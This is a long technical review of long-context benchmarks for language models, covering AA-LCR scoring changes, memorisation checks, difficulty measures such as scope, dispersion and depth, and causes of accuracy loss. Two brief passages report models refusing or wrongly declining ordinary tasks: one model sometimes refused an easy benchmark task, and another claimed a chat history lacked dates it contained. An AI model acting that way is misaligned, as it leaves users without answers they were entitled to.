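| Kimi K3 | 74.7 | 88.9 | 88.7 (Artificial Analysis), 84.3 (Mercor) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7 | 87.7 | 85.3 (Mercor) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 70.0 | 83.3 | 85.5 (Mercor) |

The estimates are within five points of Mercor's results, but the models rank in a different order. Kimi K3 is the best of the three on version 1.0 and the worst in Mercor's run of version 1.1. The test conditions also differ. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* specifies four runs per question and Gemini 3.5 Flash as the grading model, and Mercor ran GPT-5.6 Sol in its "Pro" setting. Kimi K3's two scores on version 1.1 are 4.4 points apart, so using the same version isn't enough to make different testers' scores comparable.

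The new grading model may also have contributed to the rise. When Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the graders of three tests in August, most models' scores on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks, changed by less than a point. AA-LCR scores could still have changed much more, because the test made up only 6% of the index, according to a June announcement by Artificial Analysis (2026). A 10-point change in a model's AA-LCR score would have moved its index score by just 0.6 points.

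AA-LCR scores from before September 2026 are therefore on the old scale. Comparing one model's old score with another's new score could favor the second model by a dozen points or more. For strong models, dividing the old score by 0.84 roughly converts it to the new scale. This may work less well for weak models, which might get the 16 questions wrong whatever the official answers are.

### From 69% to 89%, and out of the index

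When Artificial Analysis launched the benchmark in August 2025, o3 led with 69.3%. xAI's Grok 4 followed with 68%, then the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model, with 67%. LG's Exaone 4.0 32B was last with 14.0%. Reasoning models didn't always score higher than others. GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model with a million-token context window, beat the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

As of November 2026, the three highest scores on Artificial Analysis's page were 88.7% for Kimi K3, 88.3% for Step 5 Preview and 86.3% for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a local model.

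The rise from 69.3% to 88.7% makes progress look faster than it was, because the two scores come from different versions of the test. On version 1.0, Kimi K3 scored 5.4 points more than o3 had a year earlier. The other 14 points are the difference between Kimi K3's scores on versions 1.0 and 1.1. By the same rough conversion as before, o3 would score about 82 or 83% on version 1.1.

The top models' scores are also very close. All these scores are consistent with three runs of the 100 questions. If so, Kimi K3 gave 266 correct answers out of 300 and Step 5 Preview gave 265.

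Artificial Analysis added AA-LCR to its Intelligence Index the day after the launch, reduced its weight to 5% in September 2026, and removed it in October with version 5.0. The version history doesn't include a reason. Scores near 90% leave little room to separate the best models, which may be one reason, and the public questions may be another. Artificial Analysis had been giving more weight to tests with private questions or answers, raising their share of the index from 40% to 45% in September.

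Artificial Analysis now classes AA-LCR as a legacy evaluation. The firm says it still tests new models on some of the other evaluations it has dropped from its index, but it does not say this about AA-LCR. Future local models may therefore have no official score, and anyone who wants a score for them will have to run the questions themselves or rely on testers such as Mercor.

The index still includes a test of long documents, GDP.pdf, from the data company Surge AI. Its 100 tasks cover 4,592 pages of professional PDFs, or about 46 pages per task. Each task has about 13 grading criteria, and a model must meet all of them to pass. Models that accept images receive pictures of the pages as well as the extracted text, which puts text-only models at a disadvantage. AA-LCR gives all models the same plain text, so it remains the simpler test of whether a local model can reason over a long input.

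### Few questions, mostly about companies

A gap of a few points between two models on AA-LCR can easily be due to chance. The test has only 100 questions, so each is worth one percentage point. The questions also aren't independent, because a set of company reports has about four questions on average and a model that misreads one report may get several of them wrong.

The total score also depends mainly on questions about company documents. If one model answered 85% of the company questions and 45% of the others correctly, and another answered 70% of both, their totals would be 70.2% and 70%, although the second model would be much more useful to a lawyer or a policy analyst. Separate scores for each category wouldn't help much, because there are only six legal questions, so each one is worth about 17 points of a legal score. Someone who works with contracts needs to test models on their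 own questions or on a legal benchmark.

Artificial Analysis released the questions and answers under an open licence, and the documents were already public. Some developers may therefore have trained their models on them.

The corrected answers happen to provide a check for memorisation. A model that had memorised all the original answers would repeat the 16 faulty ones, so it could score at most 84% on version 1.1, assuming the corrections changed the substance of the answers and not only their wording. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released about two months before the corrections, scored 88.7%. It therefore can't simply have memorised all the original answers, though it may have memorised some of them or trained on similar questions.

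A more direct check is to ask the questions without the documents, which takes only minutes on a home computer. Nobody can work out from the sample question alone which company had the 13.5% decline, so a model that replies "Equinix, $901 million" has almost certainly seen the answer in training.

### Mercor's 89 additional questions

New questions of the same kind are another way to look for memorised answers. Mercor's *Long Context Reasoning (AA-LCR) Extended* adds 89 tasks to the 100 public ones and gives a highest score of 74.4%. Mercor has since listed a higher one, 79.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four of the models in that list also have a score on the original questions:

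| Model | Original questions (%) | Extended benchmark (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3 | 79.5 | −5.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 78.0 | 76.8 | −1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3 | 74.4 | −8.9 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 83.0 | 74.4 | −8.6 |

The lower scores probably cover only the 89 new questions, not all 189, even though the benchmark is called "extended". Mercor has extended other benchmarks in the same way, including Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of difficult academic questions. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 44.9% on HLE's 2,158 public questions and 70.7% on the extended benchmark, which has 447 new ones. If the 70.7% covered both groups, Terra would have needed 873 correct answers to the 447 new questions. The AA-LCR score of 74.4% is also consistent with counting only the new questions. Four runs of 89 questions give 74.4% if 265 of the 356 answers are correct, but no whole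 number of correct answers in four runs of 189 questions gives that percentage.

On average, the four models score 6.1 points lower on the new questions. They could have memorised some of the public answers, but the new questions could also be harder. Mercor's additions clearly don't always match the originals in difficulty, since Terra scored 26 points higher on the new HLE questions than on the public ones. The decline in all four models' AA-LCR scores is also weak evidence of memorisation, because they answered the same 89 questions, and harder questions would tend to lower every model's score.

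The declines range from 1.2 points for GLM-5.3 to 8.9 for Terra, possibly because some developers trained on the public set more than others. But each new question is worth 1.1 points, and models also differ in which kinds of question they do poorly on. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* advertises ready-made training tasks for AI developers, including expansions of public benchmarks, so the company benefits if customers consider the public versions overused. Developers who buy such tasks might also do better on Mercor's own tests.

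Running o3 on both sets would help separate the two explanations. OpenAI released it before the AA-LCR questions were public, so it can't have memorised their answers. If o3 also scored about six points lower on the new questions, they would be harder. If it did equally well on both sets, memorisation would be the more likely explanation for the newer models' decline. Until someone runs this test, harder questions are enough to explain the gap. If the new questions are at least as hard as the old ones, memorisation has added at most about six points to these four models' average score, apart from chance differences between two fairly small sets of questions.

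## What makes one question harder than another at the same length

A model can fail on a long document because the document is long or because the question is hard. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes tests of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on three artificial tasks at the same input lengths, with 30 trials per length. The model found a planted fact every time in inputs of up to 28,000 tokens, and at that length it scored 90% on identifying the most common words. When it had to follow a variable through six steps, it succeeded in about 30% of trials at 16,000 tokens. Running only the last task could therefore lead someone to underestimate how well Qwen3-8B answers simpler questions at that length.

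### How much evidence, and how far apart

*Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) proposed two terms for describing differences in difficulty between questions. Scope is the amount of information a question requires, and dispersion is how hard that information is to find. The paper illustrates both with the Wikipedia article on New York City. A question about the city's population has small scope and low dispersion, because one short, easily found passage answers it. Counting the syllables in the article has the largest possible scope, because every word matters, but low dispersion, because there is nothing to search for. Asking whether the mayor took office before or after Hurricane Sandy requires facts from two places. Asking what makes the city prominent in the world has large scope and high dispersion.

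Goldman and colleagues defined both terms in words and deliberately left the measurement open. In October 2026, Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, supplied formulas. Let $L$ be the number of tokens in the text, $S$ the number in the passages that support the answer, and $H$ the number from the start of the first such passage to the end of the last. Then

$$\text{scope} = \frac{S}{L}, \qquad \text{dispersion} = \frac{H - S}{L - S}$$

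Dispersion is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between the first and last relevant passages. It is 0 when the relevant passages form a single block and 1 when they extend from the first token to the last. The table shows the calculation for three 200-token passages in a text of 100,000 tokens.

| Passages start at token | S | H | Scope | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000, 50,000 and 90,000 | 600 | 80,200 | 0.6% | 79,600 / 99,400 = 0.80 |
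| 10,000, 11,000 and 12,000 | 600 | 2,200 | 0.6% | 1,600 / 99,400 = 0.016 |

Both questions need the same amount of text, but in the second case, a person who finds one passage will see the other two within a couple of pages.

The formulas only approximate the ideas behind them. Dispersion depends only on the outermost passages, so moving the middle passage in the first row from token 50,000 to token 11,000 would leave it at 0.80. Scope is a proportion, whereas Goldman and colleagues meant an absolute amount. The same 600 tokens are 0.6% of a 100,000-token text and 6% of a 10,000-token one, so anyone comparing documents of different lengths should also record $S$.

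Goldman and colleagues also count information as more dispersed if its wording obscures it or if it appears in fewer places, but the formula includes neither factor. In the frozen-food example, the ready-meals note would be much easier to find under the heading "Adjustments needed for comparing 2024 and 2025", but the formula would give the same dispersion.

### Counting dependent steps

Qin and colleagues add a third property, reasoning depth. They represent the steps from evidence to answer as a graph of single operations, such as looking up a fact or comparing two numbers, and count the operations in the longest chain where each depends on the one before. Reading an answer straight from the text has a depth of 1. "Which film was released first, *Bichunmoo* or *Musa*?" has a depth of 2, because the model can look up the two release years independently but needs both to compare them. Comparing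 ten films would still have a depth of 2, but a larger scope.

The two questions about the frozen-food division differ in all three properties, if each relevant passage has 200 tokens:

| Question | Scope | Dispersion | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the division's revenue in 2025? | 0.2% | 0 | 1 |
| Did it grow, excluding the business it bought? | 0.6% | 0.30 | 3 |

The second question has a depth of 3 because the model has to look up the figures, adjust each year's revenue, and compare the results. AA-LCR's question about Equinix has a depth of 4 if the reports don't state the percentage changes, because the model has to take three dependent steps to identify which adjusted EBITDA to look up.

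Depth doesn't measure how much searching a question requires. Qin and colleagues don't count alternatives that a solver considers and rejects, so the Equinix question has the same depth whether the folder covers three companies or thirty.

### Results from 6,550 questions

Qin and colleagues built a benchmark called LURCH (Long-context Understanding and Reasoning from Contextual Hints) to find out whether these properties matter in practice. They started with 323,040 questions from 26 existing sources and kept 6,550 from 17 of them, including parts of Loong and LongBench v2. The texts are real documents of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, with a median of 103,000. They removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer without the text.

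Answering the median question requires only 0.66% of the accompanying text, or about 660 tokens in 100,000. The evidence is in more than one place for 89% of the questions, and 65% require at least two dependent steps.

Four models answered every question three times. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash are hosted models, while Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B are small enough to run locally. The researchers then fitted a regression for the expected score $y$, a number between 0 and 1:

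$$\mathbb{E}[y] = \sigma\left(\alpha_{\text{source}} + \alpha_{\text{model}} + \sum_{k=1}^{4} \beta_k x_k\right)$$

The four $x_k$ are length, scope, dispersion and depth, each on a logarithmic scale, and the function $\sigma$ keeps the prediction between 0 and 1. The $\alpha$ terms account for differences in how hard the sources are and how good the models are. Each $\beta_k$ gives the effect of one property with the other three held fixed.

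The table shows how much the predicted score changes when a property rises from fairly low (the 25th percentile of its source) to fairly high (the 75th percentile).

| Property | Change, all questions (points) | 95% interval | Change, nine sources with varied depth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | −2.14 | −3.07 to −1.20 | −2.72 |
| Length | −1.66 | −2.49 to −0.83 | −2.12 |
| Depth | −1.60 | −2.35 to −0.85 | −3.02 |
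| Dispersion | −1.10 | −1.84 to −0.36 | −0.77 |

Overall, scope has the largest effect, and depth matters about as much as length. But the overall figure for depth is misleadingly low, because in eight of the 17 sources the 25th and 75th percentiles of depth are the same, so depth is counted as having no effect there. In the other nine sources, which contain 3,471 questions, depth has the largest effect of the four factors.

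Length also lowers scores more on some questions than on others. Going from a fairly short to a fairly long text lowers the score by 0.75 points when the scope is small and by 1.64 when it is large. The drop is 1.13 points when the evidence is closely grouped and 2.01 when it is scattered. It also seems to be 0.66 points larger for deep questions than for shallow ones, but this difference could be due to chance. A test made up of lookup questions may therefore make a model seem more tolerant of long documents than it would be in synthesis.

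A question that is moderately demanding in several ways can be harder than one that is very demanding in only one, so a question isn't necessarily easy just because none of its ratings stands out. Qin and colleagues found 164 questions that were above their source's median on all three properties but not in the top tenth on any. The models scored 5.4 points below their average for the source on these questions. They scored only 2.8 points below it on the 345 questions that were in the top tenth on one property and no higher than the median on the other two.

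#### The two local models

Going from fairly shallow to fairly deep questions lowered the score of the smaller local model, Qwen3.5-4B, by 2.78 points and that of the larger one, Qwen3.8-27B, by 0.66, the largest and smallest drops among the four models. Greater length also lowered both Qwen models' scores by about one point more on deep questions than on shallow ones, compared with a third of a point more for the hosted models, though only the 4B model's result is clearly distinguishable from zero. A test for choosing between two sizes of local model should therefore include questions that take several dependent steps, since simple lookups may not reveal the difference.

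Scope had a less consistent effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 1.55 points higher on questions with a larger scope, perhaps because a larger body of evidence is sometimes easier to find.

Qin and colleagues don't give a separate average score for each model, so LURCH doesn't show how far the local models are behind the hosted ones. Their figures for groups of questions imply an average of about 85% across all four.

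### How much the LURCH results can support

The effects are small. The models score 85% on average, and the largest effect in the overall results is only about a seventh of the 15 or so points they lose. The way the researchers chose questions may have reduced the effects. Where a source didn't mark the evidence, they kept a question only if Gemini 3.7 Flash answered it correctly from the selected passages in all three attempts. This confirms that the passages are sufficient, but it also removes questions that a strong model can't work out even with the evidence, and depth would probably matter most on those questions.

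Scope, dispersion and depth also add little to predictions of which questions a model will get wrong. Adding them to a prediction that already uses the source, the model and the length reduces the error by another 0.58%, though adding length to the source and the model reduces it by less than 0.1%. Knowing only the source of a question reduces the error by 4.51%, against 0.60% for knowing only its length. If a tester can record only one thing about a question, the kind of task is the most useful.

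Depth is also hard to measure. Two language models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, drew the reasoning graphs, and their graphs gave the same depth for only 65.6% of the questions. The depths rarely differed by more than one step, but many questions have a depth of only 1 or 2, so one step is a large difference. The researchers used Gemini's graphs after two people had compared a sample of 40 pairs. Random errors in the depth labels would tend to make the measured effect smaller than the real one.

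A more basic limitation is that LURCH shows only associations. Deep questions may also have longer answers or more technical vocabulary, and the regression can't separate depth from everything that goes with it. For example, questions that were high on both dispersion and depth scored 8 points below average, the worst result for any pair of properties, but 62% of them came from SciTrek, a set of counting and sorting questions about scientific articles. Among questions with highly dispersed evidence, the deep ones scored 6.7 points below the shallow ones with SciTrek included and 0.8 points below without it.

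### Experiments that hold the length fixed

Experiments can separate causes more cleanly by changing the question and keeping the text the same. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) does this with logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a list of facts and rules, and the model has to decide whether a statement follows from them. A comparable text would be a policy that lets employees use a payroll system if they have approval and training, and that sets further conditions for approval.

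In the researchers' first set of puzzles, deeper questions came with longer lists. Depth and length were so closely correlated (0.97) that a regression attributed almost the entire decline in accuracy to length. The researchers then asked questions of different depths about the same lists, which had a median length of about 2,600 tokens. Four open-weight models, three of them small enough to run locally, averaged 85.5% on questions that a single fact could settle and 68.3% on questions with ten levels of rules. Guessing would give 50%. Deeper questions also require more of the rules, so scope rises with depth in this test and may account for part of the drop.

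In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of evidence instead. They scattered between 1 and 20 short records through essays and asked models small enough to run locally to count them. In texts of only 1,000 tokens, with reasoning mode off, the median accuracy of 12 model groups was 100% for three records, 30% for ten and 0% for twenty. Reasoning mode raised every group's average accuracy, by 28 to 63 points, over texts of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens.

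Even with reasoning, small errors accumulate. Shan and colleagues approximate the chance of a correct count of $N$ records as $(1-\gamma)^N$, where $\gamma$ is the chance of an error on each record. At a 2% error rate, a model would count 5 records correctly 90% of the time and 20 records 67% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to finding every termination clause in a folder of contracts.

#### PredicateLongBench

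*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) tests several kinds of difficulty at about 128,000 tokens. In the basic task, a model reads about 26,000 random eight-letter strings and must find the only five consecutive strings in alphabetical order. The other tasks change what the model must check, how much it must rule out, or what else is in the list. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three hosted models at high reasoning settings and for the largest Qwen model tested.

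| Task | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find five consecutive words that contain given letters | 87 | 95 | 93 | 45 |
| Find five consecutive words in alphabetical order (basic task) | 97 | 62 | 43 | 0 |
| Find the longest run in alphabetical order | 23 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Basic task with eight near-matches scattered through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Basic task with the same near-matches close to the answer | 98 | 70 | 64 | 0 |
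| Basic task in 20 lists, with false matches across the boundaries | 1 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

Comparing neighbouring words is harder for most of the models than checking each word separately. Opus 4.6 is an exception only because it sometimes refused the easier task. Finding the longest run is harder still. The correct answer is the same five words as in the basic task, but the model also has to check that no other run in the list is longer. In business documents, "name a contract with a renewal clause" and "name the contract with the longest renewal period" differ in the same way.

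The near-matches are runs of five words with one pair in the wrong order. When Jain and Velingker scattered eight of them through the list, all the models failed almost completely. When they placed eight close to the answer, the hosted models did at least as well as they had with none. The length and the required steps were the same in both cases, so the position of the misleading material clearly caused the difference. This suggests that eight outdated versions of a clause would cause more errors spread across a folder than collected in one appendix. Qin and colleagues use "dispersion" for something slightly different, the spread of the evidence itself.

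A question can also be harder when there are more candidates to search. Switching to shorter words increased the list from 26,000 to 60,000 words with no change in the number of tokens, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%. Scope, dispersion and depth would hardly change. A table of 3,000 short entries may therefore be harder to search than several pages of prose with the same number of tokens.

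The tests behind the scores in the table allowed 16,000 output tokens, including reasoning, and running out was the most common cause of failure. Raising the limit to 128,000 increased GPT-5.4's score on the basic task from 62% to 92%, but made hardly any difference with scattered near-matches.

The collapse is also much less severe in natural language. Jain and Velingker repeated the experiment with the words of real documents from LongBench v2. With scattered near-matches, Opus 4.6's score fell from 61% to 49%, GPT-5.4's stayed at 36%, and Gemini's rose from 6% to 11%. The results for random strings therefore show what can make a search difficult, but greatly overstate how much it would matter in a company report. The benchmark is also poorly suited to comparing local models, because even a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters scored zero on every task involving alphabetical order.

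### The kind of reasoning

Questions of the same depth can still differ in difficulty, because depth counts every step equally. *WildTrace* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 481 questions about incident reports and novels by how the pieces of evidence are related. The table gives the average score of 18 models on each type, with an invented example.

| Relation | Invented example | Average score |
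|---|---|---|
| Several conditions that identify one thing | Which valve was both overdue for inspection and open at noon? | 70% |
| Comparison | How did the causes of the two leaks differ? | 61% |
| Chain, sequence, cause or best explanation | Which decisions led to the explosion? | 53–54% |
| Counterfactual | What would have happened if the alarm had worked? | 49% |

The counterfactual question is hard partly because the model must keep what happened separate from what would have happened. These averages come from different questions about different documents, so they don't isolate the effect of the relation, but they are still a good reason to record each question's type along with its three numbers.

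### Rating one's own questions

The following procedure takes a few minutes per question once the answer is known.

1. **Ask the model the question without the document.** If it answers correctly, replace the question. Chen and colleagues rejected 38% of their candidate questions with a check of this kind.
2. **Mark the passages that support the answer.** Leave out each in turn and see whether the answer still follows from the rest. In the frozen-food example, leaving out either note changes the answer, so both are necessary.
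3. **Calculate scope and dispersion.** Record the number of evidence tokens as well, especially if the documents differ in length.
4. **Write down the steps and count the longest chain.** Put one operation in each step, leave out any double-checking, and treat independent lookups as parallel. A second person should count too, since the depth is often debatable.
5. **Note the type of question and anything that could mislead.** *LongCrafter* (2026), which includes a rubric for rating difficulty, has a separate rating for similar or competing evidence. In a company report, this might be last year's figure or the same figure for another division. Note also roughly how many entries the model has to search.
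6. **Ask the question again with only the marked passages.** This shows whether the model can do the reasoning when it doesn't have to find the evidence.

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, used a similar comparison on five local open-weight models. If $A$ is the accuracy on a group of questions, the share of the evidence's benefit that survives in the full document is

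$$R = \frac{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{none}}}{A_{\text{evidence}} - A_{\text{none}}}$$

Suppose a model answers 5% of the questions correctly without the document, 85% with only the marked passages and 45% with the full 100,000 tokens. Then $R$ is 40/80, or 50%. The model can do most of the reasoning but loses half the benefit of the evidence when other text surrounds it. If it had scored 45% with the marked passages and 43% with the full document, $R$ would be 95%, and a shorter document would hardly help because the questions themselves would be too hard for the model.

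## Why answers get worse as the input grows

The text around the evidence can lower a model's accuracy in several ways, and the remedies differ. If the model confuses a current figure with a similar one from an outdated report, removing that report helps. If it misses a note because the note and the question use different words, rewording the question may be enough.

### Attention spreads over more tokens

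A token's attention weights always add up to one, so any weight that goes to irrelevant text is unavailable for the evidence. Suppose one token among $n$ is relevant, and its score is $\Delta$ higher than the score $s$ that all the others share. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weight on the relevant token is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{s+\Delta}}{e^{s+\Delta} + (n-1)\,e^{s}} = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}$$

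With $\Delta = 10$, $e^{\Delta}$ is about 22,000. The relevant token then gets 69% of the weight in an input of 10,000 tokens but only 18% in one of 100,000. Solving for $\Delta$ gives the gap that a certain weight requires:

$$\Delta = \ln(n-1) + \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

The gap $\Delta$ has to grow by 2.3 for every tenfold increase in tokens, so the relevant token would need $\Delta = 12.3$ to keep its 69% of the attention at 100,000 tokens. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the same logarithmic growth for groups of relevant tokens.

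A trained model can partly compensate by learning to give relevant tokens higher scores. A fact also usually takes up several tokens. Ten relevant tokens, each with a gap of 10, together get 69% of the weight even in an input of 100,000 tokens. A model also has many attention heads in each layer, so a few of them can pick out the fact and pass it on to later layers. Accuracy can therefore be higher than 18% even when a single relevant token gets only 18% of the weight.

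Training can greatly affect how much attention a model gives to the content of its input. In *FocuSFT* (2026), on a sample of 4,096 tokens, the content received 13.5% of the attention after standard fine-tuning and 41.4% after fine-tuning with the paper's own method. Much of the rest goes to the first few tokens, which absorb attention when nothing else is clearly relevant.

Developers can also change the attention mechanism. In top-$k$ sparse attention, each token attends only to the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. *DashAttention* (2026) explains that this limits dilution however long the input is, but the model then has to keep the right tokens. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) blames dilution for models' failures to find documents in very long inputs. One remedy it tests is multiplying attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input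 length.

### Where the evidence is

*Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, describes the best-known position effect. They gave models a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and changed that document's position. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle.

Newer models show much smaller differences between positions. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test with 20 documents, five positions and 500 questions in each of four languages. The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst positions, with reasoning mode off.

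| Model | English (points) | Average of four languages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

A gap of two or three points is only 10 to 15 questions out of 500, and the best of five scores will nearly always be a little above the worst, so chance could explain much of the gap for the larger models. Reasoning mode made the scores of two DeepSeek models even more uniform. But 20 short passages probably come to only a few thousand tokens, so these results may not hold for a full annual report.

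In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school maths problem in the middle or at the end of other text, in inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. When the other text consisted of solved maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B, an older small model, got 94% of answers right with the problem at the end of 64,000 tokens and none with it in the middle. Three newer and much larger models, GLM-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6, scored within four percentage points of their end-position results when the problem was in the middle.

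The newer models did worse when the surrounding problems had no solutions. Across the three lengths tested, these models and a fourth, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, lost 16 to 56 points when the target problem was in the middle of the input. Many of these errors may come from confusion about which problem to solve. Among the five older models, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. When Wikipedia and news text replaced the surrounding problems, three of the five stayed within four points at every length, though Qwen2.5-7B still lost 30 points at 64,000 tokens.

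These drops overstate the risk for ordinary document work, because Zhang and colleagues moved the question along with the facts. Someone who asks about a report can put the question last. When the researchers added a second copy of the problem at the end of an 8,000-token input, all nine models scored within four points of their normal results with the problem at the end.

Tests that keep the question apart from the evidence give mixed results on whether the evidence's position matters. Chroma tried 11 positions in its needle test and found no notable differences. In *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) found that most models coped with evidence in the middle but were still sensitive to the spacing between relevant facts. In *SynthDocBench*, which has 200 generated reports averaging 51 pages, the middle third was hardest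 for five of six models that read page images. In *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?*, Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026) also found that position effects persist in modern models.

One explanation is that the architecture favours the start and end of the input. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives a dip in the middle for untrained transformers and reports that it deepened during the first 100 training steps, though later training could still reduce it. Position may also matter less in practice than in controlled tests. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites evidence that the effect becomes marginal in retrieval systems when the same bias applies to misleading passages.

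### Distances that are rare in training

Models get little training in connecting distant pieces of text. Long texts are scarcer than short ones, and even a long text contains few distant pairs of tokens. A training text of 32,768 tokens has 32,767 pairs of neighbours but only 768 pairs that are exactly 32,000 tokens apart. Most of the clues to the next word are also nearby, so much of training doesn't require a model to connect distant passages.

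The way a model represents position adds to the problem. Attention alone takes little account of word order, so most current models use rotary position encoding. Before comparing a query with a key, the model groups the entries of each vector into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. For a pair that turns by $\theta_k$ per token, the rotations of a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ differ by

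$$\theta_k\,(i-j)$$

The comparison therefore reflects how far apart the two tokens are. Some pairs of dimensions complete a rotation every few tokens and track exact word order, while others take tens of thousands of tokens and track rough distance.

Suppose a slow pair takes 100,000 tokens to complete a turn, and the training texts had at most 32,768 tokens. During training, this pair never went further than a third of a turn. Two tokens 80,000 positions apart differ by four fifths of a turn, an angle the model was never trained to interpret.

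YaRN, a common method for extending a context window, reduces such angles to the range seen in training. To make the window four times as long, it divides the speed of the slow pairs by four, so that 80,000 tokens correspond to a fifth of a turn. It leaves the fast pairs unchanged, which preserves information about the order of neighbouring words. It also multiplies the attention scores by about 1.3 for a fourfold extension, which counteracts some of the dilution. But distances that used to have clearly different angles now have more similar ones, and the model has not been trained on these smaller differences unless the developer trains it further.

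Chroma used YaRN to extend the context window of the Qwen models it tested from 32,768 to 131,072 tokens. The models' results above 32,768 tokens therefore reflect both longer text and stretched position encodings. Anyone whose documents fit in the original window can avoid this complication by leaving YaRN off.

Changing the position encoding without retraining the model shows how much the encoding matters. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares several methods on NoLiMa, a test in which the question and the fact share hardly any words. One method, STRING, reuses the position values that appeared most often in training. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 26.7%, still below the unmodified model's 36.7% at 4,000 tokens, so position encoding accounts for at most part of the decline. Another method, Self-Extend,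 improved the same model's NoLiMa score but made almost no difference to its results on a more ordinary question-answering task at 32,000 tokens.

Additional training also helps, so the architecture can't be the only cause. In *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs* (2026), Xiao, Xie and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 artificial exercises with inputs of up to 24,000 tokens. Its average score on six benchmarks with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens rose from 46.3% to 54.0%. The exercises covered reasoning as well as retrieval, so better handling of distance was probably only one reason for the improvement.

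### Similar passages and different words

A few passages similar to the relevant one can do more harm than a large amount of unrelated text. If four misleading tokens score one point below the relevant token in the dilution formula, each has a weight proportional to $e^9$, or about 8,100. Together they receive as much attention as about 32,000 unrelated tokens. In an input of 10,000 tokens, the weight on the relevant token would fall from 69% to 34%.

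Chroma tested how misleading sentences affect accuracy, using a question about the best writing advice from a college classmate. The sentence with the correct answer said to write every week. One of four misleading sentences gave a professor's advice, and another described advice that the narrator no longer believed in. Adding one misleading sentence lowered accuracy, adding all four lowered it further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. By contrast, unrelated forms did little harm to accuracy on the medical questions in MLCR.

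Chroma also compared answer sentences that closely resembled the question with ones that expressed the answer less directly. Models usually handled both in short inputs, but their accuracy fell faster with length when the resemblance was weak. The question and answer stayed the same as the input grew, so the extra text must have caused the decline.

In another experiment, Chroma asked models 306 questions about chat histories of about 113,000 tokens, then repeated the questions with only the relevant parts, which averaged about 300 tokens. All the models did better with the short version. Claude models had the largest gaps, mostly because they declined to answer when unsure. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, replied that the history didn't give the dates of two events, although it did. Chroma sells retrieval technology, which is more useful if long inputs work badly, but it has published its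 code so that others can repeat the tests.

Unexpectedly, all 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text. Chroma offers no firm explanation. Real documents are coherent, so a test with shuffled filler may overstate how well a model handles them.

#### NoLiMa

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tests models with questions they can't answer by simply matching words. In one item, the text says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question is which character has been to Helsinki. The model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki, because the question shares no words with the sentence about Yuki except perhaps common ones like "the". At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models tested scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

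The researchers also placed the fact within the last 2,000 tokens and lengthened the text before it. Accuracy still fell on the harder questions, so distance from the question wasn't the only problem. But the results don't completely isolate the effect of word overlap. Chroma points out that 72.4% of the pairs of questions and facts need outside knowledge, which small models are more likely to lack.

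*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* gives scores for two small models on NoLiMa and on the more ordinary question-answering task:

| Model and task | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | Share of the 4,000-token score kept at 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 27.2% | 17.2% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, question answering | 86.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% | 89% |
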